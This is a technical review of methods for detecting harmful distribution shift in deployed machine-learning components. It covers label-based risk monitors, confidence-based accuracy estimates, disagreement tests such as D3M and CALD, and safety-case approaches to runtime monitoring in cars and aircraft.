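In the experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 inputs for the second model to label. For an image classifier facing gradually increasing noise, the running risk crossed the threshold at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method using no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, the risk crossed the threshold at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels at about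 step 530. When GPT-4.1 provided the extra labels, the new method's average alarm time fell to step 450.

These savings are useful but modest, since the operator still needs hundreds of true labels. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Many operators would want a stricter limit, which would make every method slower.

The deployed component can even serve as its own second model, but not with a loss that only counts right and wrong answers, because the two sets of answers would always match. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss on the component's predicted probabilities, and the alarm came at step 760 rather than 790.

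### Monitoring a forecaster's probabilities

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Its probabilities can become too extreme even if its best guess is right as often as before. Farran's PITMonitor detects such changes using the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual one. If a shop's forecaster gives a 30% chance of selling 80 units or fewer and the shop sells 80, the PIT is 0.3. A calibrated forecaster produces PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident one produces too many near 0 and 1.

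PITMonitor ranks each new probability integral transform (PIT) value among all the earlier ones and scores the evidence that the ranks are not evenly spread. It combines scores from tests that start at every possible time, since nobody knows when a change will begin. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, it stops and raises an alarm only when the combined score reaches 20.

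PITMonitor tests whether the pattern of PITs is stable, not whether it shows good calibration. It raises no alarm for a forecaster that has always been overconfident, but may raise one for a forecaster that becomes better calibrated. It therefore uses outcomes without measuring harm. Farran suggests looking at the PITs after an alarm to see which way they moved, but an operator who wants to know about harm also needs a risk monitor.

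Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the rest. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent errors with earlier ones, did better on every measure, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27 and 115 cases. Four of the other six detectors, run on their default settings, gave false alarms in more than 90% of streams. ADWIN lacks a guarantee for a stream of unlimited length, but PITMonitor also has a weakness on long streams, because its score may grow too slowly to catch a change after a long stable period.

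### Labels that are late, missing or altered

Podkopaev and Ramdas's false-alarm guarantee still holds when labels arrive late and in batches. But if a lender has to wait a year to see who defaults, its newest labels describe loans it granted a year ago. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) recommends monitoring inputs in such cases, as a signal that it is time to pay for labels. This is sensible, but input monitoring can also be slow. In one of the paper's chest X-ray tests, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result, and samples of 4,000 did so only after the share of male patients had risen by 40%. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

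Labelling enough cases becomes too expensive when failures must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 100,000 cases, an operator needs about 300,000 labelled cases without a failure. An operator can use a stream of labels to check that the failure rate is below 5% or 1%, but the labels are of little use for the rarest and worst failures of a car or an aircraft.

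Missing labels are a more serious problem when the component decides which cases get labeled. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those default. Of the 400 it refuses, perhaps 100 would have repaid, or perhaps 300. The recorded default rate is 5% either way, so a scorecard could become far too strict without the recorded outcomes showing it. Model-generated labels don't solve this, because the correction that Zhang and colleagues use would come from approved applicants and might not hold for refused ones.

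The lender could approve a random one in 20 of the applicants it would normally refuse, and count each of their outcomes 20 times. Some of these loans would end in expensive defaults, and the estimate would be rough because it would rest on only 20 extra outcomes from this group. Otherwise, the lender can measure risk only on the loans it normally approves.

A component can also change the outcomes used to judge it. For example, hospital software might flag 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, 60 of whom would do so without extra care. If nurses respond and prevent 40 of these cases, the records will show 20 correct warnings instead of 60, so the software will look less accurate as care improves. A classifier can also look more accurate than it is if a radiologist sees its answer before writing the label and tends to agree with it. Hiding the output from the radiologist until the label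 is written fixes the second problem. Fixing the first would require withholding either the warning or the care from some patients, which a hospital may rightly refuse to do.

The shift can also affect software that writes labels. Kore and colleagues cite research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If the share of obese patients rose, a program that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes might make more mistakes, and the classifier's measured performance would be wrong.

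### What an average can hide

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings it was used to detect, hardly changed during the first wave. A test that combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. They conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance.

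If only outcomes matter, the steady AUROC was arguably the right answer, because the classifier still ranked images for those findings about as well as before. But an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, since a fall of 0.14 in that finding's AUROC lowers the average by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. AUROC can also stay high while the classifier misses nearly every true case, as happened with edema at Stanford. And a new disease that has no label of its own cannot appear in any of these scores.

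The remedy is to monitor each important risk separately, which requires more labels. If 14 monitors like the one in the worked example share the 2.5% allowance, each score must reach 560 instead of 40. At an error rate of 25%, that takes about 120 labelled cases instead of about 70, and the alarm line also moves up slightly.

Input monitoring has no obvious advantage in identifying which changes matter clinically. In the same study, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to do so. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and AUROC was fairly stable under most of the changes they simulated.

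### When the loss and the input-answer relation come apart

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a model comes from a limited class, such as straight-line classifiers, its loss can rise without concept shift, and can stay steady even though the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

The relation between inputs and correct answers can change while a model's loss stays the same. Suppose a model must answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, and four types of input, A to D, are equally common. At first the correct answer is "yes" for A, B and C and "no" for D. Later it is "no" for A and "yes" for the rest. The correct answers for A and D have reversed, but always answering "yes" is still the best option and its error rate is still 25%.

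The XOR problem from the first SafeML experiments shows how a shift in inputs can make an accurate classifier fail. The correct answer is "yes" in the bottom-right and top-left corners of a square and "no" in the other two. If all the early inputs come from the bottom corners, a classifier that outputs "yes" on the right and "no" on the left makes no errors. If the inputs then move to the top corners, it gets every one wrong, although the correct answer for each corner hasn't changed.

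Hinder and colleagues also tested detectors, including ADWIN, that look for changes in a model's errors, and found that many raised far too many alarms. KSWIN was the most dependable. In Farran's later test, KSWIN raised false alarms in 97% of streams. This may be partly because those streams contained 2,500 stable cases before the change, while Hinder and colleagues used blocks of 250.

A monitor meant only to detect higher risk still works in both examples, because the overall risk is unchanged in the first and has risen in the second. But the loss can mislead an operator who uses it to decide what to repair. In the XOR case, retraining the straight-line classifier on recent inputs alone would fix the top corners but make it wrong on every input from the bottom ones, so the operator needs a more flexible model if those inputs might return. The yes-to-everything model's mistakes have moved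 from D to A. If A and D are groups of patients, those in A have started to receive wrong answers, and only a separate error rate for each group would reveal this.

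## The case for reading a shift through the model's own behaviour

Outcome monitors need labels, while input monitors react to harmless changes as readily as to harmful ones. On the middle view, operators can do without new labels if they include the deployed model in the test, because a change in the inputs does harm only where the model is weak.

Suppose 60% of a component's inputs are of type A, 30% of type B and 10% of type C. It errs on 2% of type A and B inputs and 30% of type C inputs, so its overall error rate is 4.8%. Now suppose a tenth of all inputs change type. If they move from A to B, the error rate stays at 4.8%. If they move from A to C, it rises to 7.6%, and if they move from C to A, it falls to 2%. The total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is 0.1 in all three cases.

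Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, state the general rule as their Lemma A.12:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E_P[(r(X,Y) − 1)·ℓ(f(X),Y)].

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and r is the new frequency of each input-label pair divided by its old frequency. The rule is exact if the new data contain no pair that was impossible in the old data. Correctly answered cases add nothing to the sum, so the change in error rate depends only on how the shift reweights the cases the component gets wrong. Finding those cases requires labels, and without them an operator has to guess where they are from how the model behaves.

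### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence to estimate the error rate on new, unlabelled inputs. An engineer first chooses a threshold t so that the share of labelled reference cases with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate on that data. The share of new inputs with confidence below t then estimates the new error rate.

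For example, a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled X-rays wrong. The engineer sorts all 1,000 by confidence and finds that 100 fall below 0.72, so the threshold t is 0.72. At a new hospital, 360 of 2,000 unlabelled X-rays fall below 0.72, so the estimated error rate is 18%.

Even on the reference data, an overconfident classifier might have an average confidence of 97% but an accuracy of 90%. Average confidence would then be a poor estimate of accuracy, whereas ATC starts from the known error rate. ATC also works with other scores, such as entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account.

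The number of reference X-rays below the threshold matches the number of errors, but they aren't all errors. Of the 100 X-rays below 0.72, perhaps 60 are misclassified, and the other 40 errors are among the 900 above it. On the reference data, the 40 correct classifications below the threshold offset the 40 errors above it. If the classifier is still wrong at the new hospital on 60% of the X-rays below the threshold and 4.4% of those above, its true error rate is about 14.4%, so the estimate of 18% is too high. When confidence falls, ATC is therefore accurate only if the classifier also becomes less reliable at a given level of confidence. This often happens. Garg and colleagues note that networks whose confidence matches their accuracy on one dataset seldom keep that match on another. The loss of reliability may partly offset the overestimate, which could help explain why such a simple method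 works.

Garg and colleagues' method of estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence works fairly well. They tested it on image and text datasets with several network designs, and on shifts that included artificial noise, new versions of old datasets and new subgroups. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that no method of this kind, including theirs, can work for every shift. An operator can compare the estimate with a tolerance, but the method sets no limit on the rate of false alarms. With 2,000 inputs, sampling error is under two percentage points. Collecting more inputs would reduce that error but would not correct a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

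### Confident errors

The worst case for ATC is a new kind of input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays in the example arrive with 200 more, all misclassified at a confidence of 0.99. The true error rate rises from 10% to 25%, but still only 100 of the 1,200 inputs fall below the threshold, so the estimated error rate drops to 8.3%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain how such errors arise in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what a dog looks like. If a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A standard measure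 of distance between features separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues use cases like this to criticise most methods for computing out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are inside the network, and low confidence means that the network does not strongly favour any one of its known labels. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution, and they argue that no better formula for the score will solve this problem.

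Their evidence against feature distance is strong. They trained a separate classifier on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which an operator could not do in advance, and even that classifier could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. In another test, they kept only the combinations of features that best separated the two kinds of image, which raised the distance method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made the method worse at detecting others, so an engineer who doesn't know what data to expect can't choose them. The same objection applies to the later version of SafeML, which measures distance in a network's last layer.

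Much of this criticism doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to predict errors, so it doesn't apply to ATC, which aims to estimate an error rate. If the classifier is unsure about a blurred X-ray from the hospital where it was trained, a confidence-based OOD score wrongly marks the image as unfamiliar. The low confidence is still a good warning of error, because the classifier may well be wrong. Conversely, the classifier may be confident and correct about a clear X-ray from a new machine. An OOD detector that ignores this image has failed at its task, but the patient is not harmed.

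When the network confidently calls a dog a cat, the input is unfamiliar and the answer is wrong, so confidence fails both as an OOD score and as a predictor of error.

Confident errors don't require a new class either. The XOR classifier was trained only on the bottom corners and its output doesn't depend on height, so it is just as confident about the top corners. When the inputs move there, ATC estimates an error rate of zero, although every answer is wrong.

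### Searching for a model that disagrees

The XOR classifier's confidence does not reveal a problem, but a second model could. Many rules fit the bottom corners perfectly, and some of them give the opposite answers at the top. A disagreement test looks for such a rule by training a second model to answer correctly on known data while contradicting the deployed model on new data.

If the new inputs resemble the known ones, the rival model cannot disagree with many of the deployed model's answers on them without becoming less accurate on the known data. If it can disagree freely, the known data did not determine the right answers for the new inputs. This is a reason to doubt the deployed model's answers, though they may still be correct.

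Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced one such test, Detectron, in 2023. As Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues describe it, Detectron trains a small group of competing models and bases its result on the share of the new batch where they disagree with the deployed model. Each check requires the original training data and a round of retraining. That data may be unavailable if a hospital has no right to keep it or a small device can't store it.

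Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a method called D3M to avoid both requirements. (Krishnan co-wrote this paper and the 2026 one, so much of the evidence on these tests comes from one research group.) D3M samples alternative answers instead of training rivals:

1. Engineers train the network with a special last layer. For each input, it produces a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of a single set of scores.
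2. They draw many random batches from held-out reference data. For each batch, they sample many sets of alternative answers and record the highest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers.
3. In use, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in all but a chosen share, α, of the reference batches.

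If α is 10%, for instance, the maximum might exceed 24% in only one reference batch in ten. A new batch with a maximum of 36% would then set off the alarm.

### What the D3M guarantees cover

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, assuming two classes and no concept shift. This version searches all models with a low error rate on the old distribution for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rate is greater on the new data, the test will very probably detect the shift, given enough inputs. The number of inputs needed depends on the rise in disagreement minus twice the model's error rate. If disagreement rises by 30 points,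 a model with a 10% error rate needs roughly four times as many inputs as one with a 5% error rate.

The idealised test can miss a shift when the deployed model is mediocre. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a rival with the same error rate may already disagree with it on 40% of the old inputs. The maximum disagreement among rivals may then be no higher on the new data, even if some other rival disagrees with the model more than it did on the old inputs. In that case the chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

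A more basic problem is that these results concern disagreement, while the operator cares about errors. If errors increase without concept shift, disagreement can increase too, because the rule that gives the correct answers is a possible rival. The converse is much harder to establish. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that more disagreement implies more errors if the disagreement rate rises by at least twice the total variation between old and new inputs, plus a margin. But no shift can meet this condition, because the disagreement rate cannot rise by more than the total variation, a limit their proof also uses.

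The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover benign shifts in which the inputs move to a region where the old data don't settle the correct predictions but the model happens to be right. The paper comes close to acknowledging this when it explains that its definition treats a shift as deteriorating if the model's performance on the new data is uncertain. It also shows that the largest possible rise in disagreement equals total variation minus a term that can be small for very flexible models. For a flexible enough model, most shifts count as deteriorating, and the disagreement test works much like a distance test.

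The practical version of D3M also differs from the idealised one in that it samples the alternative answers for each input separately, so no single rival model produces the whole set. On average, the disagreement rate then equals the probability that the model gives to its non-preferred classes, after an adjustment that makes the probabilities less extreme. This makes D3M similar to a confidence monitor, so it could miss confident errors, as ATC does.

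### Disagreement tests on real shifts

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues compared detection rates on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model that predicts heart disease moves between hospitals. The second uses CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of small photographs that imitates the CIFAR-10 set. In the third, a model detects cancer in tissue slides that different hospitals stained and scanned. The table gives the detection rates for batches of 50 inputs with α at 10%.

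| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-against-new classifier | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Deployed classifier's output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The CIFAR-10.1 column gives the best evidence for disagreement tests. The shift is so subtle that the distance tests did no better than chance at this batch size, yet Detectron and D3M usually detected it. On the heart disease data, the simple classifier trained to tell old data from new did best. D3M was also erratic there, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs.

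These figures don't cover benign shifts. The main evidence on those comes from hospital records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to admissions from later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and its competitors all detected the shift. An operator would want both results, but they include only one benign shift, which was gradual.

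### CALD

TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained models for tabular data. Given some labelled rows, they predict the labels of new rows without retraining. These models, called prior-fitted networks, learn from millions of artificial datasets in which the labelled rows and the new rows always come from the same source, so they can fail without warning when the new rows come from somewhere else. Training a second copy for comparison would be far too expensive.

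Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD) for these models. It briefly retrains only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class probabilities. CALD trains the decoder to give the right answers on a small labelled set, the anchor, and to contradict the model's original answers on the new batch. After 50 steps, it records the loss on the anchor and restores the decoder.

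CALD signals a shift when the decoder's loss on the anchor rows is low. The procedure aims to make the decoder contradict its earlier outputs on the new rows while still performing well on the anchor rows. The decoder can do both if the new rows are very different from the anchor rows, but if they are similar, the two aims conflict and the anchor loss stays high. CALD determines what counts as low by first running the same procedure on batches of reference data.

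The probability of an alarm when nothing has changed is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of reference batches. With α at 5% and 50 batches, that is about 7%. This guarantee requires the operator to fix all the settings in advance. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee, it doesn't limit alarms after a benign shift.

A separate theorem gives a condition under which the anchor loss will be lower on shifted data. For T steps of size a, the expected loss with unshifted data exceeds the expected loss with shifted data by at least

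T·a·(γ − ε·B) − a remainder of order (T·a)².

Here γ measures how strongly the two aims conflict on familiar data, ε measures how much the features of the new inputs overlap with those of the anchor, and B combines several constants. The theorem is useful only if ε is below γ/B. The supporting argument guarantees this only for extreme shifts, where the total variation approaches 1 and the old and new inputs hardly overlap. It also relies on a result about networks with a single attention layer, while TabPFN and TabICL have many.

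Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues report that the condition failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. They also measured the conflict between the two aims directly and found it weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten. So the mechanism seems real, but for ordinary shifts the case for CALD rests on experiments.

### CALD on harmful and benign shifts

The main experiment covered 14 shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. They set each detector to raise an alarm on 5% of unshifted batches. The table shows unweighted averages of the published rates for CALD and four of the 15 methods they compared it with.

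| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Confidence alone | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, a feature distance | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.94 | 0.17 |

MMD detects nearly every shift, harmful or not, a weakness the middle view is meant to correct. CALD with TabICL is much better at ignoring harmless shifts. Its advantage over plain confidence is less certain because it comes from a single income dataset, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points and CALD raised no alarm, while the confidence monitor always did. Without that dataset, the two score about the same on benign shifts, at 0.50 for CALD and 0.52 for confidence.

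For each dataset, the researchers also chose the size of CALD's retraining steps using data they knew had shifted, which an operator wouldn't have. The limit on false alarms doesn't cover results obtained this way. They report that a fixed step size gives similar detection on average.

Some of the benign alarms are hard to justify. On records of diabetes patients, the model was 2.3 points more accurate after the shift, yet CALD raised an alarm on 92% of batches with TabPFN and on all of them with TabICL. With TabPFN, the drop in anchor loss was larger than in three of the four harmful cases that the researchers examined for comparison. Other alarms are borderline. On a bank's marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and CALD almost always raised an alarm. These alarms count as false under the 4.8-point cut-off, but a bank that tolerated a drop of only four points would have wanted them.

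Lemma A.12 helps explain the false alarms. The change in error rate depends only on the cases the model gets wrong, while CALD's anchor loss depends on the whole batch. In one artificial test, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues moved points along the boundary between two classes, which left accuracy unchanged. CALD responded little to a small move but did respond to larger ones.

They take the lemma to show that no monitor based on a model's features can respond perfectly to harm. The lemma itself is an identity about error rates and doesn't cover monitors, so this conclusion is an interpretation, but a reasonable one. A monitor that reacts to changes among correctly answered cases can raise an alarm when no harm has occurred, and separating those cases from the errors requires labels.

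To reduce benign alarms, they suggest that CALD raise an alarm only if the model's confidence has also fallen. This resembles the difference of confidences, a method that estimates lost accuracy from the fall in average confidence. The extra condition can only remove alarms, and it would also remove correct alarms about confident errors.

CALD can miss some of those errors even without the extra condition. If dogs and cats have nearly the same features, a retrained decoder cannot change its answers for the dogs without making errors on the cats in the anchor. The anchor loss then stays high, and CALD raises no alarm. A test that retrains the whole network might learn to distinguish the two, but it would need the time and training data that D3M and CALD were meant to save.

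## The case for treating an alarm as a loss of evidence, not of accuracy

To a safety engineer, an alarm can be correct even if accuracy has not dropped, so some of the benign alarms counted against CALD might not be false. Similarly, a lift may work perfectly on the day its inspection certificate expires, but its owner can no longer use the certificate to prove it.

A safety case sets out engineers' grounds for relying on a system. As Hodge and colleagues describe the process, engineers start from the ways the whole system could hurt someone, work out what each component must do to prevent that, and test the component against those requirements for a stated environment and under stated assumptions. Someone must approve the case before release, and engineers must then maintain it while the system is in use and log anything that would invalidate it. On this view, a shift alarm belongs in the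 log because it suggests that an assumption has failed.

### From a test result to a safe car

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the example of a driving assistant for motorway roadworks. It relies on a neural network that finds traffic cones in camera images. In tests, the network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. To get from that figure to a safe car, a safety case needs an argument something like this:

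1. The network found 95.66% of the cones in the test images.
2. The test images represent the conditions in which the car is meant to use the network.
3. The car is in those conditions now.
4. Therefore the network is finding about 95.66% of cones now.
5. The rest of the car can cope with the cones the network misses.

Events on the road cannot change the test result. A monitor that checks the weather or the car's speed gives evidence about step 3, and one that compares live images with the test images gives evidence about step 2. If either premise fails, step 4 loses its support, though it may still be true. Checking step 4 directly requires labelled images from the road.

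Herd and Heinemann give each claim three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, they are:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The cone test gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The best estimate of the success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, which here is 95.6%. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because they can't be sure how good the test data are.

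With these numbers, an engineer can separate lost evidence from lost accuracy. Suppose the images change, and the engineer decides to give the old test a hundredth of its weight, as if it had covered about 24 cones. The estimate falls to 92% and uncertainty rises to 0.08. Now suppose the images stay the same but the network misses 100 of the next 200 cones. If the engineer pools these with the test, the estimate is again 92%, but uncertainty stays at 0.001. On the safety-engineering view, a shift alarm is a reason to raise uncertainty, but only observed misses are a reason to raise disbelief. The view includes no rule for how far to discount the old test, and the hundredth used here is arbitrary.

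In a driving simulator, Herd and Heinemann's own monitor checks what share of the nearby cones the network has missed in each frame, and counts the frame as a violation if the network missed at least half. It updates belief in the claim every ten frames. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, whereas a violation moves belief to disbelief at once, more sharply than an ordinary Bayesian update would. When the network missed several cones in one scene, probably because they were partly hidden, belief dropped and then slowly recovered.

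This monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on an ordinary road. For evidence that engineers revisit only occasionally, Herd and Heinemann also suggest letting uncertainty grow while no new evidence arrives and using a drift monitor to trigger a reassessment, but they leave the details to future work.

Developers have started to make such connections. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. For each condition designers monitor, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that they record the assumption at stake, the signal and its update frequency, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. A population stability index with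 a cut-off of 0.25 covers only the signal and the threshold.

### Stating the operating conditions

Checking that a car is in its intended conditions requires stating those conditions in measurable terms. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself. They list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and what each ability depends on, such as light and weather. They then work backwards from hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, to the conditions that could contribute to them. The resulting operational design domain has numerical boundaries. For instance, the densest grade of fog is visibility below 60 metres, and rain is classed as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

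Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance expect that simulations may show the car failing inside its initial limits, so they use decision trees to learn better limits from simulated drives. The learned limits are not obviously easier to trust, because as printed, one rule places a car outside its domain above about 44 km/h, while another places the same car back inside it above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy.

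Even a well-defined domain can contain conditions that the component can't handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the network may also fail to learn a European sign, either because the sign is rare and the training set has too few examples of it, or because of the training settings its developers chose. A monitor that checks only the domain's stated conditions would not detect either failure.

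### Three kinds of monitor on a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds according to what they examine:

- **Operational design domain (ODD) monitors** check the stated operating conditions, often with separate sensors. Most use fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify.
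- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors** look for inputs unlike the training data, and examine only the inputs.
- **Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors** look for signs of error in the model's internal features or outputs.

Under this scheme, many methods that researchers call OOD detectors are OMS monitors. If a network's internal features look abnormal, an engineer can't tell whether the image was strange or the network misread an ordinary one. In the cone argument, ODD monitors bear on step 3, OOD monitors on step 2 and OMS monitors on step 4.

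Dario and colleagues tried all three on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. The stated conditions included clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a position and attitude within set limits, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images met the position and attitude limits, so the researchers discarded the rest. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

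The ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset didn't record the weather. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor rejected detections whose features, taken just before the network's output, fell outside the range for correct detections. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked something that didn't closely match it.

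The table shows the results on the ordinary test images, with rates calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate in rejected images | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues emphasise on this basis that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance at picking out errors. The OMS monitor alone left almost as low an error rate among accepted images as all three together, while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

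This is a poor result for anyone who wants a monitor to predict errors, but it fits the evidence view well. Leaving the network's stated limits took away the justification for relying on it, even though it was almost as accurate outside them as inside.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with blur, noise, fog and extra brightness, at three levels each. In the densest fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right about 71% of them. Most of those rejections were false alarms if judged by accuracy, but they were correct under the safety case, because the stated conditions exclude fog. The ODD monitor had no weather data with which to enforce that condition, so the OOD monitor in effect enforced it.

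The OMS monitor did badly on some of the altered images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only about one error in 17. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest. They also conclude that their monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

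*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), an earlier paper by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, argues against OOD detection as a goal. Guérin and Delmas both worked on the runway study too. The paper argues that a monitor exists to reject wrong outputs before they do damage, and that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for error. Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. When the researchers brightened small photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Each answer was either right or wrong, but there was no obvious brightness at which the photographs became unfamiliar.

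They then tested the best case for OOD detection by simulating a perfect detector, which rejected every image from an unfamiliar dataset and accepted every image from the familiar one. They ran it on 27 datasets with two networks each. Some datasets contained new classes of object, which the networks could only misclassify. Even in those tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. It missed more errors in tests with altered images and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

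The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it could be much worse in real use. A network with 94% accuracy misclassifies about six in every hundred familiar images. A perfect detector of new classes would therefore catch 94% of the errors if half of all images show new classes, but only about 14% if one image in a hundred does.

So a detector of unfamiliar inputs can't reliably catch wrong outputs. On the evidence view, it doesn't have to. The cone network's test result already includes 106 misses on familiar images, and the safety case has to show that the rest of the car can cope with misses at that rate. The input monitor is there to show when that rate may no longer apply. Guérin and colleagues' other complaint, that a perfect OOD detector rejects many correct answers, is harder to dismiss.

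### Separate evidence for each situation

An engineer who discounts an entire test result because the weather has changed discards evidence that still applies. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a separate count of successes and failures for each. Each new labelled result updates only the situations in which it may have occurred. If a sensor gives an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

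Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to a network that finds pedestrians in photographs taken from cars. The table gives the counts, the estimated share of pedestrians the network finds, and the uncertainty, calculated the same way as for the cones.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
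| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

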